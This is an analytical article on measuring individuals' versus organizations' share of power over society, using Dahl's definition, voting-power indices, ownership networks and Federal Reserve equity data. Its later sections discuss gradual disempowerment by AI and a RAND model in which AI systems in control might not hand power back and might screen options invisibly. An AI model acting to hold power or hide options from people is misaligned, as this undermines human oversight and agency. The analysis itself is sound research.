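# Measuring how much power over society's direction individuals hold compared with organizations

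## What steering power is and why its share is hard to count

Steering power is the ability to change what a society does on important matters, such as whether it goes to war, what it taxes and which technologies it builds. Some of this power lies with individuals, meaning people who act in their own right, and much of it lies with organizations, meaning companies, state bodies, unions, funds and associations that can own property, sign contracts and decide as a unit. Lawyers make the same distinction between natural and artificial persons. The distinction is needed even if organizations are seen as only instruments of the people who run them, because a person with a company's money behind them can do things they could not do alone.

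Political scientists and sociologists have long asked how steering power is divided between individuals and organizations, but nobody has a settled way to answer the question. Researchers have many partial measures, built from shareholdings, votes, court records, lobbying registers and surveys. Judging how good these measures are requires a definition of power precise enough to compare them against.

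### Power as a difference between two probabilities

*The Concept of Power*, a 1957 paper by the political scientist Robert Dahl, gives the usual starting definition, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The most important word is "otherwise". Dahl imagined a man on a street corner who orders passing drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who directs the same traffic into a side street does have power over the drivers.

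To turn this into a quantity, let $p_1$ be the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and $p_2$ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power, which Dahl labelled M after the German *Macht*, is

$$M = p_1 - p_2$$

Suppose the US Senate would vote to raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appealed for it on national television, and with probability 0.1 if he stayed silent. His power over that vote, by that means, is the difference between the two, 0.3. A value of 0 means that a person's action has no effect, and a value of 1 means that it always brings about something that would never have happened otherwise. The value is negative when the action makes the outcome less likely, as when a father's request that his son mow the lawn reliably makes the son go swimming instead.

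Another of Dahl's invented cases shows a limit of M. A lecturer threatens to fail a student who does not read a certain book over the holidays, which raises the chance that the student reads it from 0.01 to 0.99. M is then 0.98, more than three times the president's figure, yet nobody would conclude that the lecturer is more powerful than the president. M measures how reliably one actor influences another on one issue, but not how much the issue matters or how many people it affects. Dahl acknowledged that there is "no valid way of combining the three variables" of scope, number of people and change in probability into one scale. Anyone who wants a single figure for a whole society has to answer that objection.

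The other difficulty is $p_2$, since it concerns something that did not happen. Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 US senators by their influence on foreign policy and tax votes between 1946 and 1954. No record existed of who had worked for or against each bill beforehand, so they used each senator's recorded vote instead. Dahl saw that a senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it would rank at the top, although he is following the Senate and influencing nobody. He called this the problem of the chameleon. The necessary observations are missing even for the Senate, which votes in public, so they are unlikely to exist for a cabinet or a boardroom.

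In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, Riker (1964) discussed Dahl's formal definition alongside another, which defines influence as restricting the range of possible outcomes. This second definition is close to a criticism that two other political scientists were already making of Dahl's fieldwork.

### Agenda control and the shaping of preferences

In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, Dahl used a rough test of a person's influence: he counted how often that person pushed an important policy through against opposition, vetoed someone else's, or initiated one that nobody opposed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that such a count covers only half of the subject. People also have power when they keep a conflict from reaching a decision, and when they do this well, it leaves no trace in any particular decision.

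Bachrach and Baratz took their best example from Dahl's material. New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, worked with a group of prominent citizens, the Citizens Action Commission, which never vetoed any of his proposals. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the lack of vetoes would fit equally well with a commission so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike.

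Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this kind of agenda control "nondecision-making" and illustrated it with a study of a small American town. The school administrators there had real grievances but kept quiet, because rural values dominated the town, the town settled its business by unanimous vote and non-professionals held the leading posts. Bachrach and Baratz argued that a researcher can observe the latent grievance and the rules and habits that suppress it, even if the nondecision itself is invisible. That seems right for a patient fieldworker studying one town, but it is much harder to see how to turn such observations into a national statistic.

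The sociologist Steven Lukes later added the shaping of preferences. *Lukes on power* (2010) summarizes his view that people sometimes willingly act against their own basic interests, without coercion, because those above them have changed what they want. These people don't have even a latent grievance. To detect this kind of power, researchers have to establish what people would have wanted without the shaping, and competent researchers may well disagree about that. They also have to rule out the possibility that people limited their wishes to what looked feasible without anyone having arranged it, as people often do.

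Dahl conceded that a ruling group might manufacture a false consensus, but he insisted that nobody could confirm this without examining concrete decisions. That is a reasonable rule of evidence, though counting decisions understates the power of those who set agendas and shape opinion. Parties, broadcasters and ministries do much of this, so a plain count of decisions probably overstates individuals' share of power.

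### Resources, outcomes and dependence

Since nobody can observe M across a whole society, researchers measure things that lie near it.

A resource measure covers what an actor can use, such as money, shares, votes or legal rights. Such measures are common because the data are comparatively easy to get. Dahl described resources as the base of power, inert until someone exploits them. Bachrach and Baratz went further and called it a mistake to treat the instruments of power as power itself. They imagined an armed sentry who orders a stranger to halt. The stranger wants to die, so he keeps walking, and the sentry gives him what he wants by shooting him.

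An outcome measure captures how closely results match what an actor wanted. This is nearer to the ordinary meaning of power, but the man on the street corner would score perfectly on it, as would a president who sends Congress only bills that most members already like. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2012) discusses the suggestion that some people get their way without trying, because circumstances suit them, and that analysts then mistake their luck for power. Anyone who finds that policy tracks a group's wishes has to consider whether the group was just lucky.

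A dependence measure captures how much one actor needs what another supplies, and so how much bargaining power the supplier has. Bachrach and Baratz quote a newspaper columnist on the quarrel between the United States and France in the early 1960s. The United States was the strongest member of the Western alliance, but President de Gaulle could defy it at little risk because it could not withdraw its nuclear protection from Europe without disaster for itself. A resource measure ranks the United States first by a wide margin, and only its dependence on a defended Europe explains why that lead gave it so little influence over France. A weakness of dependence measures is that they count leverage people could use even if they never organize to use it.

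### From power over one matter to a share of the whole

A share needs three further ingredients: a list of decisions, a weight for each, and a rule for attributing each one to somebody. If $w_i$ is the weight of decision $i$, and $a_i$ is the fraction of the credit for it that goes to individuals, then

$$\text{share of individuals} = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The arithmetic is trivial, and all of the trouble lies in filling in the symbols.

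Dahl criticized a well-known study of a large Southern city in which the researcher asked local leaders which ten of forty people they would choose to decide on an unspecified community project. The answers suggested a pyramid with a few top leaders. If the researcher had asked separately about taxes, schools and new industry, the answers might have shown a different leadership for each. Even a list of actual decisions would leave out those that agenda control prevented.

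Deciding how much weight to give each decision is no easier. Dahl compared his ability to bring ten students to a Friday afternoon exam with the New Haven police's ability to stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary unless one first decided to treat the two as comparable. One could defensibly weight decisions by the money at stake, the number of people affected or the difficulty of reversal, and these weights will produce different totals.

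Attribution causes at least as much trouble as the other two steps, though it looks like the most factual. Dahl described a company president whose senior staff obey his every announcement, but each new policy turns out to have come to him first from the head of sales. A recent and much better documented case shows how much attribution depends on the rule used.

On 23 November 2026 the ten directors of Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, voted unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). Huang had resigned less than two weeks earlier, and on 17 November the chairman had told investors that the board did not intend to bring him back. Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, quotes the company's statement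 that the board "received input from senior levels of the United States government", which the company said had satisfied the board on national security. President Trump had publicly urged the reinstatement the day before, as Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Afterwards he said, "I convinced them. I made the deal," in an interview quoted in ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026).

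A rule of formal authority assigns the decision to whoever had the legal right to make it. Only the board could appoint a chief executive, and Trump had no vote, so the decision counts as a company's.

Under a rule of personal causation, which applies Dahl's test to human beings, the decision belongs to the person whose action changed the odds. The order of events fits Trump's claim fairly well. On 16 November he said only that he would not mind seeing Huang return, and the next day the chairman ruled it out. Trump's support then grew more explicit, and Mollman relays a report by the news site Semafor that Trump telephoned into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. On that reading, $p_2$ was low, $p_1$ was high, and the decision is credited to an individual. But Trump has a stake in the claim, and Huang had offered to come back and was in talks with the directors, who may already have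 been changing their minds. We can't observe what they would have decided without the phone call.

Under a rule of capacity, the coder asks in whose name and with whose resources the decisive person acted. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) describes a weekend of strategizing by administration officials, who offered assurances to the company. An assurance about national security mattered to the board because it came from the government, so under this rule the decision counts for a state. The rule fits best with a definition of individuals as people acting in their own right, though the coder must judge whether a president who lobbies for a particular executive is acting for the state or for himself.

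An invented example shows how much the attribution rule matters. In a list of ten equally weighted decisions, individuals clearly made two, organizations clearly made five, and three resemble the Nvidia case. Individuals have a 20 percent share under either formal authority or capacity, and choosing between those rules only moves the three contested decisions from companies to states. Under personal causation, individuals have 50 percent. If the contested decisions each count double, the two figures become 15 and 62 percent. A published share is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without its attribution rule.

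An analyst who gives everyone who took part a share of the power has decided in advance that power is widely dispersed. Bachrach and Baratz illustrated the problem in a footnote about a farmer who sells a thousandth of a percent of the nation's wheat. He takes part to some degree in setting the price of wheat, just as General Motors takes part in setting the price of cars, so this method credits him with some power too.

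### Why AI makes the question pressing

Interest in such measures has revived because organizations are handing work to AI. In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to function, which gives those who run them a reason to keep people reasonably well off. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, that reason weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. Competition drives the process, since firms that keep humans in charge may lose to firms that do not. The winners can then spend their gains on political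 influence.

Under the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step, without any AI system having to seize it. In its milder form, people stay rich or grow richer while their part in economic decisions shrinks, so the loss would not show up in figures on living standards. Kulveit and colleagues called for research to estimate the degree of disempowerment, but their paper is an argument about incentives and contains no such estimate. They also wrote that individual humans' decisions still guided most economic activity. Other researchers have worried more that AI would concentrate power in a small group of people. That would look quite different in the data, because if a few owners gained what everyone else lost, the combined share of individuals could hold steady while almost every individual's share fell. A useful measure therefore has to show how power is distributed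 among individuals as well as their combined share.

An AI-mediated institution is an organization in which AI handles a small or large part of the deciding that people used to do. When a company is hiring, for example, AI may draft or advise, such as by summarizing each applicant for a manager who reads the applications and chooses. It may screen, cutting four hundred applications to five before the manager sees any. Or it may decide whom to hire and send the offer itself. Under a rule of formal authority, all three cases count the same, because in each the company hired someone. Dahl's scheme also leaves out the software, because he limited power to relations among people and human groups.

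Screening is the easiest grade to misread. The manager does choose, and a record of decisions will show that, but the software has controlled which applicants the manager considers, which is the kind of agenda control that worried Bachrach and Baratz. Drafting can also have more influence than its name implies. If a manager would hire an applicant with probability 0.3 after reading the file alone, and 0.8 after also reading a favourable AI summary, the summary has raised the probability by 0.5. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to compare similar decisions made with and without the summary, and a log of how often the company uses AI is not enough for that comparison.

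## Mathematical measures of who can decide an outcome

Dahl's measure of power depends on the probability that something would have happened anyway, which researchers can rarely observe. Where decisions follow a written voting rule, researchers can partly avoid this problem. They can go through every possible combination of votes and count how often each participant's vote changes the result. This requires no record of past behaviour, only a list of voters, the number of votes each one has, and the quota (the number of votes a motion needs to pass).

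### The Banzhaf index

The lawyer John Banzhaf published the best-known count of this kind in 1965. Lionel Penrose had devised it in 1946, and the sociologist James Coleman rediscovered it in 1971.

Suppose a company has 100 votes and a quota of 51, and an investment fund has 50 votes, the founder has 49 and a small investor has 1. *De Facto Control* (Geronimo, 2017) uses the same numbers to criticize Philippine limits on foreign ownership, which treat a holder's percentage of the votes as its degree of control.

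The first step is to list the coalitions that can pass a motion. The fund and the founder can do it with 99 votes, the fund and the small investor with 51, and all three with 100. The founder and the small investor have 50 between them and fall one short. The second step is to find, in each winning coalition, the members whose departure would make it lose. Each such case is a swing. The fund has a swing in all three coalitions. The founder has one only in the first, because when all three agree, the fund and the small investor can manage without the founder. The small investor has one only in the second. If $s_i$ is the number of swings that voter $i$ has, the voter's Banzhaf share is

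$$B_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

There are five swings, so the fund has 60 percent of the power and the founder and the small investor have 20 percent each. The founder has 49 votes but no more power than the small investor, who has one. Together, the two individuals hold half of the votes but 40 percent of the power.

A version of the index without the division has the same form as Dahl's M. If the other voters decide by tossing fair coins, the motion has a 0.75 chance of passing when the fund votes yes, because it fails only if both of the others vote no. It has no chance when the fund votes no, so the difference is 0.75. For the founder, the difference is 0.5 minus 0.25, or 0.25, and the small investor's is the same. The two probabilities in each subtraction are Dahl's $p_1$ and $p_2$, but they come from an assumption about coin tosses instead of from observation.

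### The Shapley-Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different count in 1954. They imagined voters joining a coalition one at a time, in random order, and measured each voter's power by how often that voter is pivotal, meaning that their votes bring the total up to the quota. Three voters can join in six orders. When the fund joins first, whoever joins second is pivotal, so the founder is pivotal in one order and the small investor in another. The fund is pivotal in the other four, because the two individuals can't reach 51 without it. The fund therefore has two thirds of the power and each individual has one sixth, which gives individuals 33 percent in total instead of 40.

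For $n$ voters the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

The sum runs over every losing coalition $S$ that wins once voter $i$ joins it, and each fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Small changes to the company can move both indices a long way.

| The company | Individuals' votes | Individuals' Banzhaf share | Individuals' Shapley-Shubik share |
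|---|---|---|---|
| As described, with a quota of 51 | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| The quota rises to 67 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The founder buys the small investor's vote | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The founder sells one vote to the fund | 49% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, a single vote moves to the fund and the individuals lose all their power, because the fund now has 51 votes and needs no one else's. The third row shows that the same 50 votes carry more power when one person holds them than when two people do, so totaling the scores of separate individuals understates the power they could have as a bloc.

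The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices differ sharply when there are many small holders. One of Shapley and Shubik's examples has a large shareholder with 400 of 1,000 votes and 600 others with one vote each. Suppose the large shareholder is a fund and the others are people. In a random order, the fund is equally likely to take any of 601 positions, and it is pivotal in the 400 where between 101 and 500 people have joined before it. The Shapley-Shubik index therefore gives the fund about 67 percent of the power and the individuals about 33 percent, although they hold 60 percent of the votes. The individuals' Banzhaf share is practically zero, because if each person's vote is a coin toss, about 300 of the 600 almost always vote yes, and the fund then decides the outcome.

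For the same company under the same rule, one index gives individuals a third of the power and the other gives them none. The indices disagree because they make different assumptions about how the 600 individuals vote. Coin tossing makes a nearly even split among them almost certain, while random ordering treats every level of support among them as equally likely.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, also distinguish the two types of index by purpose. Banzhaf's index measures a voter's chance of casting the decisive vote, while indices like Shapley and Shubik's measure the share of the spoils a voter can expect from bargaining. Steering power is about changing outcomes, so Banzhaf's index is more relevant, but it relies on the assumption about voters that Gelman and colleagues tested and rejected.

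### Voters who do not toss coins

If $n$ people vote by tossing coins, the chance that a given voter is decisive is about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, or about 1 in 1,250 in an electorate of a million. The same assumption implies that the winner of nearly every election of that size would get between 50 and 50.1 percent of the vote, which doesn't happen. Using US and European election results, Gelman and colleagues found that the chance of a decisive vote falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, much faster than the coin model predicts.

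Suppose that a party's vote share varies around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which is still a crude model. A voter among a million would then be decisive in about one election in 125,000, and the coin model overstates that voter's power a hundredfold. Using the raw Banzhaf figure to compare citizens with organizations would therefore overstate citizens' power, and the error would grow with the number of voters.

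Defenders reply that the indices describe an institution's rules before anyone knows who will vote in it, and that treating votes as coin tosses is the natural assumption for that purpose. This defence is fair for drafting a constitution but much weaker for measuring who holds power today. Gelman and colleagues also point out that coin tossing is only one of the assumptions one could make in advance. The assumption behind random ordering produces the $1/n$ pattern that they found.

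The indices also ignore alliances. If the fund in the first example always votes with the founder, the founder wins every vote, but the founder's Banzhaf share stays at 20 percent. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) raised this problem for company control, since shareholders do form voting blocks, and reported that power indices had not gained wide acceptance among people who study shareholder voting. Voting records could reveal the blocks, but neither index uses them.

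### An application to 49 million companies

Slow computation was another reason for the poor reception, but researchers have since found ways around it. *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2020) extended the Shapley-Shubik index to chains of ownership and applied it to 2016 data on 49 million companies and 69 million shareholders.

Their example shows why chains of ownership matter. Shareholders B, C and D own 40, 30 and 30 percent of company A. Any two of them make a majority, so each has a one in three chance of being pivotal. But D is itself a company, owned half by C and half by another investor, E. Half of the time, C gets control of D and adds D's 30 percent of A to its own, which gives it a majority. The rest of the time, C still has a one in three chance of being pivotal, so its overall chance is two thirds. B's chance is only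 one sixth, although it is the largest direct shareholder.

No computer can work through every combination of shareholders for millions of firms, so Mizuno and colleagues used a simulation instead. Their program draws each company's shareholders in random order until their votes pass 50 percent, then labels the company with its pivotal owner. It then pools the votes of all companies that carry the same label and draws again, repeating this thousands of times. The proportion of rounds in which a company carries an owner's label estimates that owner's chance of controlling it. To rank owners, they weighted each company by its revenue.

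The asset manager BlackRock ranked first on direct holdings, with expected control over firms with $1.5 trillion in revenue. When the program followed the chains of ownership upward, BlackRock fell to 31,340th place because it has large shareholders of its own. The Chinese government ranked first in that calculation with $7.4 trillion, followed by the Norwegian government with $2.6 trillion. The top twenty included seven governments and three families: the Johnsons, the Waltons, and the Porsches and Piëchs. Together, the families held about 9 percent of the top twenty's combined control, calculated from the published scores.

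That 9 percent is a poor measure of individuals in general because it leaves out tens of millions of smaller owners. But the data identify individual shareholders, so the same output could be used to calculate individuals' share by adding up the scores of every human owner. That sum would be closer to a society-wide figure than any other calculation in this family.

It would still be a figure for potential control. Mizuno and colleagues state that their index doesn't show whether China's government uses the control it could have. Their method also assigns all the power to whoever is at the end of an ownership chain, which produces some odd rankings. The Vanguard Group ranks 360,167th, while Vanguard Index Funds, which own a quarter of it, rank sixth. Those funds are pools of savers' money that the group manages, so most people would say the group runs the funds.

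Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2023), in *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network*, responded with a second measure that also credits the intermediaries along a chain. Pannone, Abeltino and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI*, adapted both measures to single companies and tested them on the Italian bank UniCredit and the energy company Enel. They found that the ultimate owners rarely exercised control alone and a small set of connected financial intermediaries shared it.

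These extensions can introduce new faults. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a critical review of such indices, notes that one of them can assign power to actors who are never critical to any coalition. That error would be especially serious when summing the power of millions of small shareholders.

### Decisive coalitions with AI members

None of these indices distinguishes a person's vote from a machine's. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), who work at the US research institute RAND, set out to track that distinction in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their model builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

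The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of participants who can settle a decision if they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. In the company with 50, 49 and 1 votes, the minimal decisive coalitions are the fund with the founder and the fund with the small investor. The only other decisive coalition is all three shareholders together.

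Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The first, the distribution of decisive coalitions, shows which participants can settle matters and with whom. Here the fund belongs to all three decisive coalitions and each individual to two. The second, minimal coalition size, is two. The third, the composition of minimal coalitions, is one organization and one individual in each case. These metrics don't depend on how likely anyone is to vote yes, so the objection to coin tossing doesn't apply. But they don't yield a percentage for individuals without a further rule for dividing the credit.

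They also describe three ways AI can erode human agency. Humans may drop out of the deciding group, AI systems may join it, or AI may control which options the group sees.

If the small investor lets an AI agent decide how to cast the one vote, the Banzhaf shares are still 60, 20 and 20 percent, but the last 20 percent now belongs to the agent. The founder, with 20 percent, is the only individual who still has voting power. The number and minimal size of decisive coalitions also stay the same, but the fund and the agent can now pass any motion without an individual taking part. If the fund also leaves its votes to an AI system, the company has a decisive coalition in which no human exercises judgment, although share ownership has not changed.

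The composition metric picks this up only if somebody lists the agent as the voter. A share register would still list the investor, and perhaps it should, if the agent votes just as the investor would have done. The line between a tool and a participant is a matter of degree, and Dahl's approach suggests how to measure it. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent votes yes when the investor wants yes, minus the probability that it votes yes when the investor wants no. The investor started with an undivided Banzhaf score of 0.25, and now has

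$$0.25 \times q$$

If an agent follows the investor's wishes nine times in ten, whether the investor wants a yes or a no, $q$ is 0.8 and the investor's power is 0.20. The investor has no power if the agent ignores those wishes.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad an AI system's authority is. Override rates are the easiest of these to collect, but people may seldom override a system either because it does what they want or because they have stopped checking. Estimating $q$ would distinguish these two cases, but it requires asking people what they want before they see the recommendation.

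AI agents also make the problem of alliances worse. If the 600 small shareholders in the earlier example all use the same AI model, and it votes their shares the same way, they become one bloc with 600 of the 1,000 votes, and whatever decides the model's vote controls the company. A calculation that still treats them as 600 separate people gives them a third of the power or none, depending on the index.

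Removing a person from the vote can raise or lower individuals' share of power, depending on the quota. If the company cancels the small investor's voting right but keeps the quota at 51, the fund and the founder need each other, and the individuals' Banzhaf share rises from 40 to 50 percent even though one fewer person has a say. If the quota instead falls to 50, a majority of the remaining 99 votes, the fund decides alone and the individuals' share drops to zero. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. Such a rule would protect people's place in the coalition, but individuals' share of power would still need to be measured, because it can rise even as the number of people falls.

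Agenda control doesn't change how many votes anyone holds, so a calculation based on the share register doesn't capture it. The calculation can include it by treating whoever screens motions as a participant. Suppose an AI system chooses which motions reach the shareholders' meeting. A motion now needs the screener, the fund and at least one of the two individuals. The screener and the fund have three swings each, and the founder and the small investor have one each, so the individuals' combined Banzhaf share falls from 40 to 25 percent. The minimal coalition also grows from two members to three, which could be mistaken for a wider spread of power if considered alone.

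An analyst doing this for a real company would need to know what the screener can block. Boudreaux calls this route practically invisible, because people never learn of the options the AI leaves out. A complete log of rejected motions would help, where one exists.

Looking for a coalition makes little sense when a system decides without a vote. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat a deployed AI system as the decision rule and propose judging it by how its behaviour responds to the preferences of the people it affects. Their work is conceptual, but it seems a better starting point than a count of voters when, for example, a benefits office has automated its rulings.

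In the RAND model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives several reasons people might be unable to leave this state. AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

Taken literally, the definition describes concentration and doesn't mention AI. A jury that must be unanimous also has a single minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and so does a company in which one person holds every share. The dangerous case is a coalition that decides everything and includes no people. Recognizing it requires the composition metric as well as the count, plus a list of decisive coalitions across courts, ministries, companies and armies, which nobody has compiled. In June 2026 RAND was still developing what Boudreaux called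 agency audits, meant to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

### Goals within a person's reach

People can do many things without a vote or a coalition's approval, such as change careers or start a newspaper. In 2025, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a measure (revised in August 2026) that covers such freedoms by scoring each person on the goals they could reach. They designed it as an objective for AI systems, which would act to keep people's power high, but in principle it can also measure power in a society.

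The measure starts from a model of the world: the states it can be in, the actions open to each person and the likely results. A goal is a set of states that somebody might want to bring about. For person $h$ and goal $g$, let $C_h(g)$ be the person's chance of reaching the goal if they pursued it, given how everyone else is likely to behave, and marked down for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

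$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of four goals without delay has 2 bits of power. Sixteen such goals give 4 bits, and a single goal gives 0. The exponent $\zeta$ reduces the weight of goals the person might fail to reach. When $\zeta$ is 2, a goal with a 50% chance of success counts as a quarter of a certain one, so four such goals together count as one certain goal, which is worth 0 bits.

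The scores of all the people then combine into

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}, \qquad \xi > 0$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets how heavily inequality counts. Heitzig and Potham allow any positive value, and this example uses 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. If two people have 2 bits each, each contributes one quarter to the sum, which is then one half, so $P$ is 1 bit. If one person has 4 bits and the other has 0, the contributions are one sixteenth and 1, and $P$ is about −0.09. The bits add up to 4 in both cases, but the equal pair scores more than 1 bit higher. The equal pair scores higher at every permitted value of $\xi$, by 0.32 bits when $\xi$ is 0.5 and by about 3 bits when it is 2.

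With $\xi$ at 1, even unlimited power for the stronger person would only bring the unequal pair up to 0. Heitzig and Potham proved a general version of this. For example, when $\xi$ is 3, no gain to seven people who start with 1 bit each can make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0. They concede that this may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

That severity would help reveal a shift of power to a few owners, because $P$ would fall sharply even if a plain sum held steady.

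The score also depends on population size, which would distort comparisons between countries. Each additional person adds a positive term to the sum and so lowers $P$. Two people with 2 bits each score 1, but a town of 1,024 people with 2 bits each scores −8. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the population to the score removes this effect and gives 2 in both cases.

A harder problem is that the measure covers people's ability to get whatever they might want, which is broader than steering power. Heitzig and Potham's goals span every state of the world in the model, so a wider choice of holidays can raise a person's score, just as a say over taxes can. The score could even rise in the milder form of gradual disempowerment, where people get richer while losing their part in decisions. An analyst could restrict the goals to matters of public consequence, but would then have to choose and defend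 the list, the same difficulty Dahl found with lists of decisions.

The measure also doesn't show what share of all power people hold, because it scores only human beings and treats companies, states and AI systems as part of their surroundings. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could score a group by the goals its members can reach together. This could make it possible to score an organization, although adding group scores to the members' own scores would count some abilities twice. They also acknowledge that an AI system might gain more power for itself than for the people it is helping. In that case $P$ would rise while people's share of all power fell.

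An older measure, empowerment, comes from information theory. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions $A$ can carry into the later state of its world $S'$:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

In this formula $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable provides about another, and the maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the available actions. A person facing a hundred buttons, each of which reliably opens a different door, has an empowerment of $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits.

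Unlike empowerment, Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for whether a person can find the option they want. Suppose that someone picks the option they intended 11 times out of 12 when there are two, and makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. Under a standard model of such errors, with $\zeta$ at 2, the person has about 0.75 bits with two options and 1.6 bits with ten, which is the number that gives them the highest score. With a hundred options, they find the intended one only a tenth of the time and have 0 bits. For someone who makes no mistakes, the two measures are closely related. Heitzig and Potham proved that in a single choice, empowerment minus a penalty for random outcomes never exceeds their own measure.

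A citizen with a legal right to comment on a thousand pages of draft rules has many formal options. Empowerment would count all of them, while a score that allows for human error would count only those the person could realistically use.

Heitzig and Potham have so far calculated the measure only for toy situations with a handful of states. Exact calculation requires working backward from the final states of the world model, which becomes impossible as the model grows, and they have left faster methods to later work. Calculating the measure for a whole country would require a model that predicts what millions of people could achieve if they tried, including many things they have never attempted. They warn that a convenient but inaccurate model would produce wishful results.

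The voting indices require much less, and they can supply the $a_i$ in the formula for a share of the whole where the decision rule is written down. The example company's $a_i$ would be 0.40 under Banzhaf's count. Legislatures, boards and shareholders' meetings all have written decision rules. A ministry has a formal signatory, but statutes seldom list the officials who must agree before anything reaches the minister. Company registers list the owners of millions of firms and the size of their stakes, which is why the one global application is about ownership.

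## Records of who owns and who controls capital

Ownership records are resource measures, and few other data cover so much of an economy. They are harder to interpret than they look because "owner" can mean the controller, who decides how to use a resource, or the beneficiary, who receives the gains from it. A shopkeeper who owns the shop is both. When a pension fund invests a nurse's savings, the fund is the controller and the nurse is the beneficiary.

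### Household shareholdings in the United States

A national balance sheet lists an economy's assets and divides each kind among households, companies, funds, governments and foreigners. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes one every quarter in its *Financial Accounts of the United States*. For corporate equities, meaning shares in listed and private companies, its statisticians estimate the total value and gather reports of what funds, insurers, banks and governments hold. Households file no such reports, so the statisticians mostly assign them the remainder. The Federal Reserve's *Release Highlights* describe the household estimates as "largely residual".

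At the end of June 2026, the division looked like this:

| Holder of corporate equities | Trillions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Households and nonprofit organizations | 52.1 | 42% |
| Foreign holders | 22.2 | 18% |
| Mutual funds | 18.6 | 15% |
| Exchange-traded funds | 12.8 | 10% |
| Pension funds | 10.2 | 8% |
| Nonfinancial companies | 3.9 | 3% |
| Insurers, hedge funds and other financial firms | 3.2 | 3% |
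| Federal, state and local governments | 0.7 | 1% |

The household share of corporate equities used to be much higher. FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, has annual figures back to 1945 for household holdings (*Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Corporate Equities; Asset, Level*) and for the total (*All Sectors; Corporate Equities; Asset, Market Value Levels*). Dividing the first by the second gives 95 percent in 1945, 86 percent in 1960, 60 percent in 1980 and 39 percent in 2000. The share reached its low of about 33 percent in 2012, though part of that year's drop comes from a change in how the Fed treats hedge funds. It has since risen to 42 percent.

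The long fall in individuals' share of stock ownership probably overstates how much power they lost. In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* that managers control a company when it has thousands of small shareholders. Individuals held nearly all the shares in 1945, but many of them had little say in what the companies did. *Economic Implications of Changing Share Ownership*, written when the individual share had fallen to 50 percent, argues that the growth of institutional ownership gave shareholders a greater role in governing companies. To that extent, power moved from one group of organizations to another, from company managers to fund managers.

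The recent rise is hard to interpret because the Fed counts shares in exchange-traded funds (ETFs) as corporate equities. Someone who buys into an ETF therefore appears as a direct shareholder, although the fund holds the stocks and the votes that come with them. ETFs had $15.7 trillion of shares outstanding in June 2026. If these were excluded, the household share would range from 34 percent, if households owned every ETF share, to 48 percent, if they owned none.

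The household figure is what remains after other sectors' holdings are subtracted from the total, so it also changes when the data on those sectors change. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) put household equities at the end of 2025 at $47.2 trillion. By September, the estimate for the same date was $44.3 trillion. The Fed had moved hedge funds into a separate sector, which accounts for about $0.9 trillion of the drop, and had revised other data. These changes lowered the household share from 42.4 to 40.8 percent, about as much as it had risen in the previous two years. The household figure still includes the holdings of universities, churches and foundations, which are organizations.

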